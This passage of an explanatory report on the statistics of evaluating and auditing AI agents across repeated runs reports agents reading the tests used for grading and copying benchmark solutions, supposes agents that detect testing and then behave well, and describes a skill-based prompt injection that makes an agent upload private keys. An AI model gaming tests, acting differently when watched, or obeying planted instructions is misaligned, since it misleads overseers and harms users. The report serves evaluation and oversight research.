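where W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' variances within tasks. The quantity ω² measures how much the difference between the agents' chances of success varies from task to task. In Miller's worked example, ω² is 1/9 and W is 1/6 for both models. With 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With 500 tasks and unlimited runs, it would still be about 4.2 points. Two versions of the same agent probably find the same tasks hard, which makes ω² smaller and the comparison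 sharper.

That gain in precision requires comparing the agents task by task. If the agents' chances of success are correlated across tasks, subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task cancels much of the variation in task difficulty. Miller calculates that, with a correlation of 0.5 and no variation between runs, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third without requiring extra runs.

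A single run of each agent can be enough if the runs on separate tasks are independent, since each task then provides fresh evidence. Miller's formula works with K = 1, and a large enough difference will show up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a comparison whose statistical test correctly described the two runs observed but couldn't establish that the methods differed. Its warning about single runs is too strict when tasks are independent, but it does apply if something affects a whole pass at once. If the server was faulty on the day the old version was tested, the fault affected every task in that pass, and only another pass could reveal it.

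### Measuring how a model tends to behave

People often describe a model's character in absolute terms, such as "refuses harmful requests" or "is honest". These are claims about a propensity, the probability that a model behaves a certain way in a certain kind of situation. If the model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, that refusal is a single sample from the distribution of its possible responses.

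The formula for scores applies here too, with situations in place of tasks. An evaluator should try many different harmful requests to estimate how often a model refuses them on average, but has to repeat each request to find out which ones the model sometimes fulfils.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 answers. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

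Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The share was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most. Of these requests, 89% fell below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. This suggests that refusals vary most where the boundary of harm is unclear, although Larsen used only keywords to sort the requests into categories.

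For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also calculated how often a small sample of answers gives the same label as the majority of all the answers. The columns for single temperatures use five answers per request, and the last column uses all 20.

| Answers sampled | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
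| 10 | – | – | – | – | 97.8% |

A single answer gives the wrong label for about 7.5% of requests when the temperatures are pooled. To exceed 97% agreement, Larsen recommends one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures, and ten when pooling. The study can't show how many answers are needed at higher temperatures, because it has only five at each temperature and a sample of all five agrees with the majority by definition.

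The majority label is also a poor target for a safety test. If a model refuses a request 12 times and complies 8 times, its majority label is "refuse", and a larger sample will only make the evaluator more certain of that label. Somebody who wants the harmful answer can ask again. The evaluator would do better to report the compliance rate, 40%, with its margin of error.

Larsen also suggests that two evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model, which is true of individual requests but much less so of the overall refusal rate. About 280 of the 876 requests to Llama received more than one label in this analysis. Even if the model had refused each of those at random half the time and never varied on the rest, its refusal rate would have a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. An evaluator who needs only the average can therefore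 use one answer per request, as long as there are several hundred requests.

### When every user trains a different model

Some developers adapt an open model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how precisely researchers can measure this effect.

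They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, then gave the resulting models 440 unsafe instructions. The harmfulness score is the share of instructions that the model fulfilled.

Across five runs of each model at temperature 0.7, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to insult Asian students, one model rebuked the user on one attempt and wrote the insults on another.

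Changing the training seed could matter more. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. With 440 instructions, random variation between answers gives these scores a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, so the 9-point gap probably also reflects a difference between the two trained versions. Fine-tuning still made both models more harmful with every seed, so the direction of the effect was much more certain than its size.

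A company therefore has to train several models with a training recipe to find out whether the recipe is safe. If it only needs to know whether its own model is safe, it can test that model, but it must test again after any retraining, even with the same data and settings.

### Behaviours that rarely occur

Suppose an agent deletes a file it shouldn't in 1% of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in K runs is

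$$1-0.99^K$$

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files in 1% of runs. An evaluation with five runs per task, a generous number by current standards, has a 4.9% chance of revealing this behaviour. The chance rises to 9.6% with ten runs and reaches 95% with 299. If customers use the agent a million times, it will wrongly delete files about 10,000 times.

What can an evaluator conclude after K runs without an incident? If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incident is (1 − p)^K. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean record hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

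$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/K}\approx\frac{3}{K}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Runs without an incident | Highest rate not ruled out | Incidents in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs could still complete ten runs without misbehaving. To rule out a rate above one incident per million uses, the evaluator would need about three million runs without an incident, which is more runs than the customers will make.

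The rule also covers only the situations that the evaluator tested. After 300 clean runs on one task, the rate on that task is probably below 1%, but the rate on other tasks is still unknown. If the evaluator instead runs the agent once on each of 300 randomly chosen tasks and every run is clean, the average rate across all tasks of that kind is probably below 1%. An agent that always misbehaves on one task in a thousand would still have a 74% chance of passing that test, and would then misbehave for every customer who gave it one of those tasks.

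### Estimating rates without waiting for the behaviour

Evaluators have two main ways to estimate a rate that is too low to observe directly. Both need more information than a record of successes and failures.

One is importance sampling. The evaluator alters the model or its instructions so that the behaviour becomes more common, runs the altered version N times, and corrects for the alteration afterwards. If p(y) is the probability of a run y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one, the estimate is

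$$\hat P(\text{bad})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{bad runs } y}\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

For example, suppose the original misbehaves once in 10,000 runs and the altered version once in ten. If each bad run is 1,000 times more likely under the altered version, it counts as a thousandth of a bad run. A thousand runs of the altered version would contain about 100 bad ones, which together count as 0.1 of a bad run, so the estimate would be one in 10,000. A thousand runs of the original would have only a 9.5% chance of containing a bad one.

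This method works best for short answers. The probability of an agent's run is the product of thousands of token probabilities, so small differences multiply. A difference of 0.1% per token becomes a factor of about 150 over 5,000 tokens, and a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The method also misses any failure that the altered version never produces.

The other approach is to extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a sample. The evaluator calculates each prompt's probability of producing a particular harmful output, directly from the model's token probabilities. Suppose the highest probability is one in 100 million among 10 prompts, one in a million among 100, and one in 10,000 among 1,000. If this pattern continues, the highest probability among 10,000 prompts will be one in 100.

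Developers can therefore use extrapolation to anticipate a behaviour that nobody has seen yet. But the evaluator can't check from the sample whether the pattern will continue. A model might behave quite differently in a few situations, such as when a prompt contains a hidden trigger phrase, and the trend among ordinary prompts would not reveal them.

### Graders that disagree with themselves

When a language model grades the runs, some of the apparent inconsistency may come from the grader. Larsen tested for this by finding requests to which a model had given character-for-character identical answers with all five seeds at temperature 0. Any difference between the labels for those answers must have come from the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.

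The grader gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and to 9 of 154 (5.8%) for Qwen 2.5 7B. Those 9 are a ninth of the 81 requests on which Qwen appeared to change its behaviour at temperature 0. The grader's inconsistency may account for more of the 81, because the test can't detect it when the answers differ even slightly.

Different graders disagree more. Claude and a larger Llama model gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 answers, and Claude was generally less likely to label an answer a full refusal. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the share of requests whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the variation this removed could be real, however, because the answers graders disagree about are often borderline.

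An evaluator can reduce random disagreement by grading each run several times. If V is the variance between gradings of the same run, and the evaluator grades each run G times, the earlier formula becomes

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{B+W/K+V/(KG)}{n}$$

The extra gradings help only with the last term. On CoworkerBench, the official judge gave the same verdict 98.1% of the time, so extra runs would help the evaluator more than extra gradings. Grading at temperature 0 may make the verdicts repeatable, but it can also make an occasional error occur every time.

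A grader's constant errors matter most for rare behaviours. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, the grader will flag about 10 bad runs and 50 harmless ones. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of the flagged rate, 0.6%, which is about six times the true rate. A person can read the 60 flagged runs and discard the false alarms, but would have to read a sample of the other 9,940 to check whether the grader had missed anything.

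### Runs that share information

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If any two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then K runs provide as much information as

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, ten runs are worth 5.3 independent runs and a hundred are worth 9.2. No number of runs is ever worth more than ten.

Runs can become correlated when agents share a memory, a folder or a website. Gao and Xiao had to isolate their stock-market agents after some copied others' work. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists solution files left in the test environment among the loopholes that models exploit. If one agent leaves its solution behind, later successes may all be copies of it.

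Sharing information between agents can also make a safety test misleading. Suppose the first of 299 agents works out that it is being tested and records this in a shared file. The others may read the file and behave well for that reason, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that a 1% rate of misbehavior was unlikely.

Runs can be correlated even when the agents don't communicate. The Network warns that a software bug or configuration change may degrade the model a provider serves, which would affect every run made while the fault lasted. Evaluators can reduce the problem by starting each run in a clean environment and spreading the runs over several days.

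When some results still depend on each other, evaluators can treat the related ones as a cluster. Miller does this for questions that share a reading passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow for this reason. The same correction works for runs that share a server or a memory, provided there are enough separate groups of runs.

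### Official guidance on repeated runs

Government guidance now recommends repeated runs but doesn't set a minimum number. In January 2026, NIST opened AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, to public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary.

In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had measured the consistency of 14 models criticize the draft for treating the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They use five runs per task themselves, which is enough to roughly distinguish a consistent agent from an erratic one, but not to find rare failures.

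Keller and colleagues published their work in February, after the draft. They distinguish the two kinds of accuracy and recommend a statistical model that estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. In tests with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower error margins than simple averages. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

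The most recent guidance is the Network's document, from July 2026. The Network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and the document draws on methods from the UK AI Security Institute. It advises evaluators to:

- run several trials per item and record how many
- use power analysis to choose the number of items where possible
- report standard errors or confidence intervals
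- weigh the use of graders that may change their verdicts against fixed rules, and check model graders against human judgements

It also warns evaluators not to tune their prompts and settings on the items they use for the final result. Otherwise, they may pick a setting that scored well by chance in the trial runs and report the chance gain as ability.

The document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes propensity evaluations. It notes that many of its practices apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for the additional problems of testing them. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent deletes the wrong file will find sound general advice in it, but no indication that ten runs without a wrong deletion are far too few.

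## What can an auditor learn from one run?

From one run, an auditor can learn what the agent did and whether it broke a rule, but not why it chose one option over another, what it will do next time, or whether another attempt would have led to the opposite conclusion. A single report can look sound even if another run would contradict it. In one experiment, agents reached opposing conclusions from the same data, and most of their reports passed review.

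### Four audit tasks

Suppose an auditor receives run A from the first section. The agent counted 4,200 customers active in the last 30 days, compared that with last quarter's 4,500, and advised the manager to spend more on keeping customers. The auditor might have any of four jobs.

| Audit task | Question about run A | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Which customer records did the agent open? | A complete log of the run |
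| Judge whether it was acceptable | Is "spend more" a fair conclusion? | The log, the company's rules, and the other conclusions that the data would support |
| Explain the choice | Why 30 days and not 90? | Runs without the suspected cause |
| Predict the next case | Will the agent use 30 days next quarter? | Many runs on similar requests |

Only the first task needs nothing beyond the run itself, and even then the log has to be complete.

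### What a trajectory leaves out

A trajectory lists the commands the agent issued, but not what the programs started by those commands did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an example involving a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that a developer supplies for a certain kind of task. An attacker adds a line to the skill that tells the agent to run a script before reporting. The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then carries out the check the user expects. The trajectory shows one command that finished successfully.

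Bühler and colleagues' tool, AgentSpy, runs the agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to another computer. In the example, the system calls show a program opening the private key and then connecting to the attacker's server. The agent doesn't write this record, so it can't leave anything out of it.

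The system record is also incomplete. AgentSpy's summary of run A would show that the agent connected to the order database, but an auditor would need the trajectory to see whether it asked for 30 days or 90. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents share the work, the auditor also has to combine logs from different programs, clocks and organisations to find out who authorised an action.

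With both records in hand, the auditor can replay the run and settle the first task, however much other runs would have differed.

### Broken rules and open choices

One run is also enough to show that an agent broke a rule. If the company forbids agents from exporting customer records, a single export is a violation, no matter how often it happens in other runs.

A run without a violation is much weaker evidence. Bühler and colleagues tested five attacks hidden in skills, with five runs each. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs. The skills were just as dangerous in the other 7, but an auditor who examined one of the 25 at random would have had a 28% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

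AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks and raised no false alarms. The four they missed all came from a script that adds a malicious address to the settings of Git, a program for sharing code. That change stays inside the folder where the agent may write, and it does harm only when somebody later sends code to the address. An auditor can therefore have a complete log and still misjudge the run if the rules don't cover what the log contains.

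Rules help even less when the agent has several defensible options. No company rule forbids a 30-day count. Whether "spend more" is a fair conclusion depends partly on what the agent would have advised after a 90-day count, which run A does not include.

### Opposing reports that pass review

Miao and colleagues tested whether reviewers can detect a slanted choice among defensible analyses. They gave agents data on the disputed effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight.

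For each question, 20 agents had a persona with one belief and 20 had a persona with the opposing belief, for 160 runs in total. Each persona was a short paragraph that ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report.

The agents' conclusions followed their personas. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, although the gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008.

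An AI reviewer from a different company looked for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the reports, three people to each, without knowing that agents had written them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas, so a failed review did not indicate a particular slant.

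These pass rates probably make the reports look better than they are. The reviewers saw only a structured summary, about as detailed as a published paper, and not the code or the other 99 models. A stricter review with full access to the code might well have failed more reports. Before the AI review, another agent had also checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reached the same verdict as the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Two reviewers who each passed three-quarters of the reports at random would agree on about 62%.

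But the experiment is realistic for the many auditors who receive only a finished report. A reviewer who checks whether a method is sound can correctly approve two reports with conflicting conclusions, because both methods may be sound.

The logs were more informative than the reports. In the first round, the two groups' estimates were nearly identical. The gap widened as the agents decided what to try next, and widened again when each agent chose which model to report. In one case, two agents got nearly the same small negative estimate of immigration's effect. The agent with the anti-immigration persona treated it as a consistent finding, while the agent with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them. Either response is reasonable, so an auditor would have to compare the two logs to suspect that the persona was influencing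 the analysis.

This experiment compares different prompts, so the gap isn't run-to-run inconsistency. But an auditor who sees one report and doesn't know the prompt faces the same difficulty.

### Showing one run out of twenty

When an agent's results vary from run to run, someone can get a slanted report without slanting the prompt. They can run several analyses and publish only those with results they like, which is called selective reporting.

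Suppose a lobbyist wants a report that immigration reduces support for social policies. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code declared support for that hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs on a neutral prompt. If the true rate is 10%, the chance that at least one of twenty runs supports it is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each of their analyses, which took roughly 15 minutes. At those rates, twenty runs would cost the lobbyist about $34 and take five hours, or much less if they ran at the same time. The lobbyist would then delete nineteen of them and give the auditor the remaining one, with its prompt, data, code and full trajectory.

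An auditor who is shown only one of twenty runs will find nothing wrong with it. The prompt is neutral, the log is complete, and the code produces the reported figures. The only problem is that the other nineteen runs were left out, and the auditor can't tell this from the log.

Suppose the agent would declare support for a hypothesis in 80% of runs if the hypothesis were true and in 10% if it were false. How much should a single report of support persuade the auditor?

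| How the lobbyist chose the run | Chance of a supportive report if the hypothesis is true | If it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the agent once and showed the result | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Ran it twenty times and showed a supportive run | Almost 100% | 88% | 1.14 |

By Bayes' rule, the auditor should multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by the ratio in the last column. The same document raises those odds eightfold or hardly changes them, depending on how many runs the lobbyist deleted.

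An auditor can detect selection within a run more easily than selection between runs. Miao and colleagues' agents chose one model out of 100, but all 100 were in the log. To detect selection between runs, the auditor needs a count of the runs from somebody who had no part in the choice, such as the company that hosted the agent.

#### How unusual is the reported result?

Without such a count, an auditor can at least ask how unusual the reported result is. Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the m-value. They collect many analyses that have passed review, and compare the reported result t₀ with the result T of an analysis drawn at random from the collection:

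$$m(t_0)=2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\,P(T\ge t_0)\}$$

A small m-value means that few of the other analyses gave a result as extreme as the reported one. A p-value instead reflects how the result of the same analysis would vary with new data.

For the immigration question, agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas produced a collection of 4,392 analyses for about $100. Miao and colleagues compared this collection with 897 analyses by human teams. If the human analyses were typical of the collection, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

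Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods agents seldom try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that didn't appear in the collection.

The m-value might also miss the lobbyist, because negative estimates are ordinary. They came from 71% of the 4,392 analyses. An agent can also reach an unusual verdict from ordinary estimates by applying a different decision rule, as the earlier experiment with Claude Code showed.

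### Why did the agent choose 30 days?

Run A's trajectory might contain the sentence "30 days is the standard definition". That sentence may not explain why the model chose 30 days, because in another run it might have written just as fluently that 90 days is standard. Some providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, as Bühler and colleagues note, so the auditor may see only the actions.

To explain why the agent chose 30 days and not 90, the auditor has to find something that made the choice more likely. Suppose the suspect is a folder of old reports that all use 30 days. Its effect is the difference between two probabilities:

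$$P(\text{30 days}\mid\text{folder present})-P(\text{30 days}\mid\text{folder removed})$$

If the agent chooses 30 days in 19 of 20 runs with the folder and in 12 of 20 without it, the folder probably explains much of the preference. If it chooses 30 days 60% of the time either way, the folder has no effect on the choice, and a random draw decided run A. The auditor can't estimate from run A alone how likely the agent is to choose 30 days with the folder or without it.

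An auditor can still use a log to rule out explanations. If the agent never opened the folder, and nothing in its instructions mentioned the contents, the old reports can't have influenced it. Bühler and colleagues use this kind of evidence to check whether agents rely on the guidance in a skill. In one task, an agent had a skill with 14 files for finding fabricated references in a bibliography. It opened one file in two runs and two files in the third. A developer would have been wrong to credit its success to the files it didn't open.

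### Three passing runs

That task shows how poorly one successful run can predict the next. All three runs used the open model GLM-5.3-flash and passed every test. In the first two, the agent looked up the references in scholarly databases. In the third, it also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo and tried one of the skill's scripts, which failed.

To compare runs, AgentSpy calculates what share of an agent's activity involved each resource r, where a resource is a command, a file or another computer. For runs a and b, the similarity within each of these three types is

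$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_r \min\left(p_a(r),p_b(r)\right)}{\sum_r \max\left(p_a(r),p_b(r)\right)}$$

where p is the resource's share of the activity of its type. The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the runs have no resource in common. For commands, the first two runs scored 0.67 with each other, but each scored only 0.36 with the third.

Over 77 tasks with GPT-5.6-terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60 across the commands, files and websites they used. When Bühler and colleagues replaced one or two of the runs with runs of a very different task, the average fell to 0.30. An agent's runs of a task are recognisably alike, but an auditor who has seen one should expect the next to differ in some of the commands, files or websites it uses.

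Bühler and colleagues then looked for behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Across three models, they found 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed. Two of the researchers separately inspected AgentSpy's report on each combination and flagged the combination if any run had done something unexpected.

| Behaviour in at least one run | Combinations flagged |
|---|---|
| **Activity unrelated to the task** | **16 of 88** |
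| Unrequested network access | 8 |
| Reading the tests used for grading | 6 |
| Exploring the rest of the computer | 5 |
| **Result reached without the skill's guidance** | **15 of 88** |
| Ignoring some or all of the skill's files | 14 |
| Using the benchmark's own solution | 2 |

The rows in each group add up to more than its total because some combinations showed more than one behaviour. One model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, accounted for 11 of the 16 combinations with unrelated activity, including all six in which an agent read the tests.

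Not all of this is misconduct. The flagged network access includes the third run's DuckDuckGo searches, and searching the web is a sensible way to check whether a reference exists. Reading the tests is harder to excuse, because an evaluator can then learn little about the agent's ability from a passing result.

Any one of the three runs was enough to flag a combination, and the published totals don't show how many runs would have done so. If only one would have, as with the DuckDuckGo searches, an auditor who examined a single run would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it.

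### When the route doesn't matter

Many programmers would reply that none of this matters if the result is right. In the essay *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (October 2026), the engineer Steven Sklar argues that the result of software work has to be exact, but the means of reaching it don't have to be deterministic. Developers have always built equally good applications with different languages and tools, so Sklar sees no reason to require an agent to follow the same steps on every run.

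The argument holds if somebody can check everything that matters about the result and the steps the agent takes to reach it can't do any harm. For example, ten runs may produce ten different proofs of a theorem that a computer can verify, and a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept any of them. The same goes for a program with a complete specification, provided the agent works in an isolated environment.

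It doesn't hold when the steps an agent takes have consequences of their own. Run B in the first section gave the same number and advice as run A, but left behind a spreadsheet of customer records.

It also fails when people want to rely on the method again. In the third run on the bibliography task, the agent flagged three references because their digital identifiers looked odd and title searches found no clear match. The skill's instructions were to look up the identifiers themselves. All three references were fabricated, so the tests passed. On another bibliography, an agent using the same method could flag a genuine paper that has an unusual identifier.

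The results of much professional work can't be checked independently. No test can show, for example, whether the manager should spend more on keeping customers. People trust such a conclusion because of how the analyst reached it, so the choice of method matters a great deal.

### Are human professionals any steadier?

Human professionals disagree too, often by more than their employers realise. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe "noise audits", in which several professionals independently judge the same cases. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same client to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. In a study of American federal judges, the average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges' sentences for the same case differed by 3.8 years on average.

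Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide this variation into three parts:

$$\text{total noise}^2=\text{level noise}^2+\text{stable pattern noise}^2+\text{occasion noise}^2$$

Level noise arises because some judges are stricter overall than others. Stable pattern noise arises because one judge may treat fraud harshly and theft leniently, while another does the opposite. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times.

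Run-to-run inconsistency corresponds to occasion noise. The large figures for underwriters and judges mostly measure differences between people, which are more like differences between models, so they aren't evidence that an agent is steadier than a person. Occasion noise is hard to measure in people because they may remember the case and repeat their first answer, but studies that have managed to measure it show that it can be large. In one study the book describes, software consultants twice estimated how long the same job would take, and their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

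The closest comparison between agents and people comes from the immigration question. Claude Code, Codex and the human teams all concluded that the hypothesis was supported at similar rates, between 10% and 15%, so one agent's verdicts varied about as much between runs as the human verdicts varied between teams. But no team repeated its analysis, so the claim that agents are less consistent than people remains unproven.

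A company can repeat an agent's analysis twenty times in an afternoon, whereas a noise audit of its staff takes weeks and interrupts their work. Agents may therefore seem less reliable than people partly because their inconsistency is easier to observe.

Colleagues can learn a professional's habits. If one underwriter always charges more than the others, a supervisor can allow for it. But if an agent chooses between 30 and 90 days at random, an auditor can learn only the odds of each choice, and that takes repeated runs.

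### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act imposes logging and consistency duties only on "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an AI agent falls into that category because of how it is used, not just because it is an agent. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), but the manager's customer count almost certainly isn't.

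These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's summary, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

#### Logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring after it goes on sale (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). This serves the first audit task well. It could also expose selective reporting, because a log of every run would include runs that were left out of a report.

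The article doesn't specify how detailed the logs must be, and a log of commands alone would miss the stolen keys in Bühler and colleagues' example. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of system events are also not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

More detailed logs can create a privacy risk. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate information about patients. An auditor who repeats such an agent's runs creates more copies of that information.

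#### Consistent performance

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that systems must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act neither defines consistent performance nor specifies how to measure it. The paper suggests that it could mean low variance over time in a measure such as accuracy. On that reading, an agent that ranks applicants correctly 90% of the time every month performs consistently, even if it would rank the same applicant first in one run and fifth in the next. The Act's wording supports this reading, because "those respects" refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, not to the answer a particular person receives.

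Technical standards could settle the question, and providers that follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. A draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May.

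#### Can a sample of runs be enough?

Neither article requires a provider to run the same task more than once. But Article 15 also requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and a well-chosen sample of runs can justify a figure with a margin of error. The sample can't show that every run will be acceptable, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

The "throughout their lifecycle" requirement is harder to meet with one round of tests. If the provider changes the model, the tools or the instructions, the sample comes from an earlier version of the agent. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

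Detecting drift also takes repeated runs. Suppose the manager's agent counts over 30 days in 60% of runs and over 90 days in the rest, and an auditor tests it once in January and once in March. The two runs will differ with probability

$$2\times 0.6\times 0.4=48\%$$

even though the agent hasn't changed. They will match 52% of the time, and might well match even if it had. With only one run on each date, the auditor can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation.

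*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates that put an upper bound on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task within a given number of attempts. The certificates hold only under assumptions that audits don't test, including how well test results carry over to other conditions. Changing those assumptions can substantially change the certified number of attempts.

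Jenkins and colleagues want researchers to work out when a single certification is enough and when an agent needs continuous checks. If an agent varies from run to run, its provider could repeat a fixed set of tasks several times before release and again after every change, then compare the results. The logs under Article 12 would add evidence from real use, although customers rarely make exactly the same request twice.

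## Can disagreement between runs help an overseer?

Disagreement between runs can help an overseer decide which answers to check, at least when each question has one right answer. It is a poor guide on underdetermined tasks, where runs may give different answers that are all good, or all give the same wrong answer. Researchers can also use differences between runs to find which steps in a run affected its outcome. They disagree about whether inconsistency makes a badly behaved agent less dangerous.

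### Disagreement as a warning

An overseer who can't check every answer can run the agent several times on each task, accept the answer where the runs agree, and send the rest to a person. This requires no answer key or access to the model's internals. It relies on the idea that an agent will usually repeat an answer it can work out, while its guesses will vary from run to run.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Aman Mehta had four models answer 200 questions ten times each, for a total of 8,000 runs. For each question, an agent had to find two relevant documents among ten and combine facts from them. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on the questions they handled most consistently and 41% to 65% of the time on those they handled least consistently. The gap partly reflects how hard the questions were, but an overseer can still treat inconsistency as a warning that an answer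 may be wrong.

Mehta used a score called AUROC to measure how well disagreement detects failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed question shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen solved one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The last three columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, show what a reviewer would find among the flagged questions.

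| Model | AUROC | Questions flagged, of 200 | Errors found | Errors found by picking as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 43 | 31 of 57 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 49 | 22 of 44 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 62 | 22 of 39 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 88 | 21 of 33 | 15 |

Disagreement between runs is clearly a useful signal for Gemini, but a reviewer using it to check Claude's answers would read 88 of them to find 21 errors and would still miss 12. These results are also somewhat better than an overseer could expect, because Mehta reports whichever measure of disagreement worked best for each model, and an overseer has to choose one in advance.

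Whether disagreement helps depends on what the overseer compares. Yagubyan found that agents were right 90.2% of the time when their runs used similar sequences of tools, and 61.2% when they didn't. Because the first difference between runs appeared in the first two steps 60% of the time, Yagubyan suggests monitoring only those steps. But in Mehta's data, agreement at the second step predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, so it is usually worth waiting to compare final answers.

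### Answering only when three runs agree

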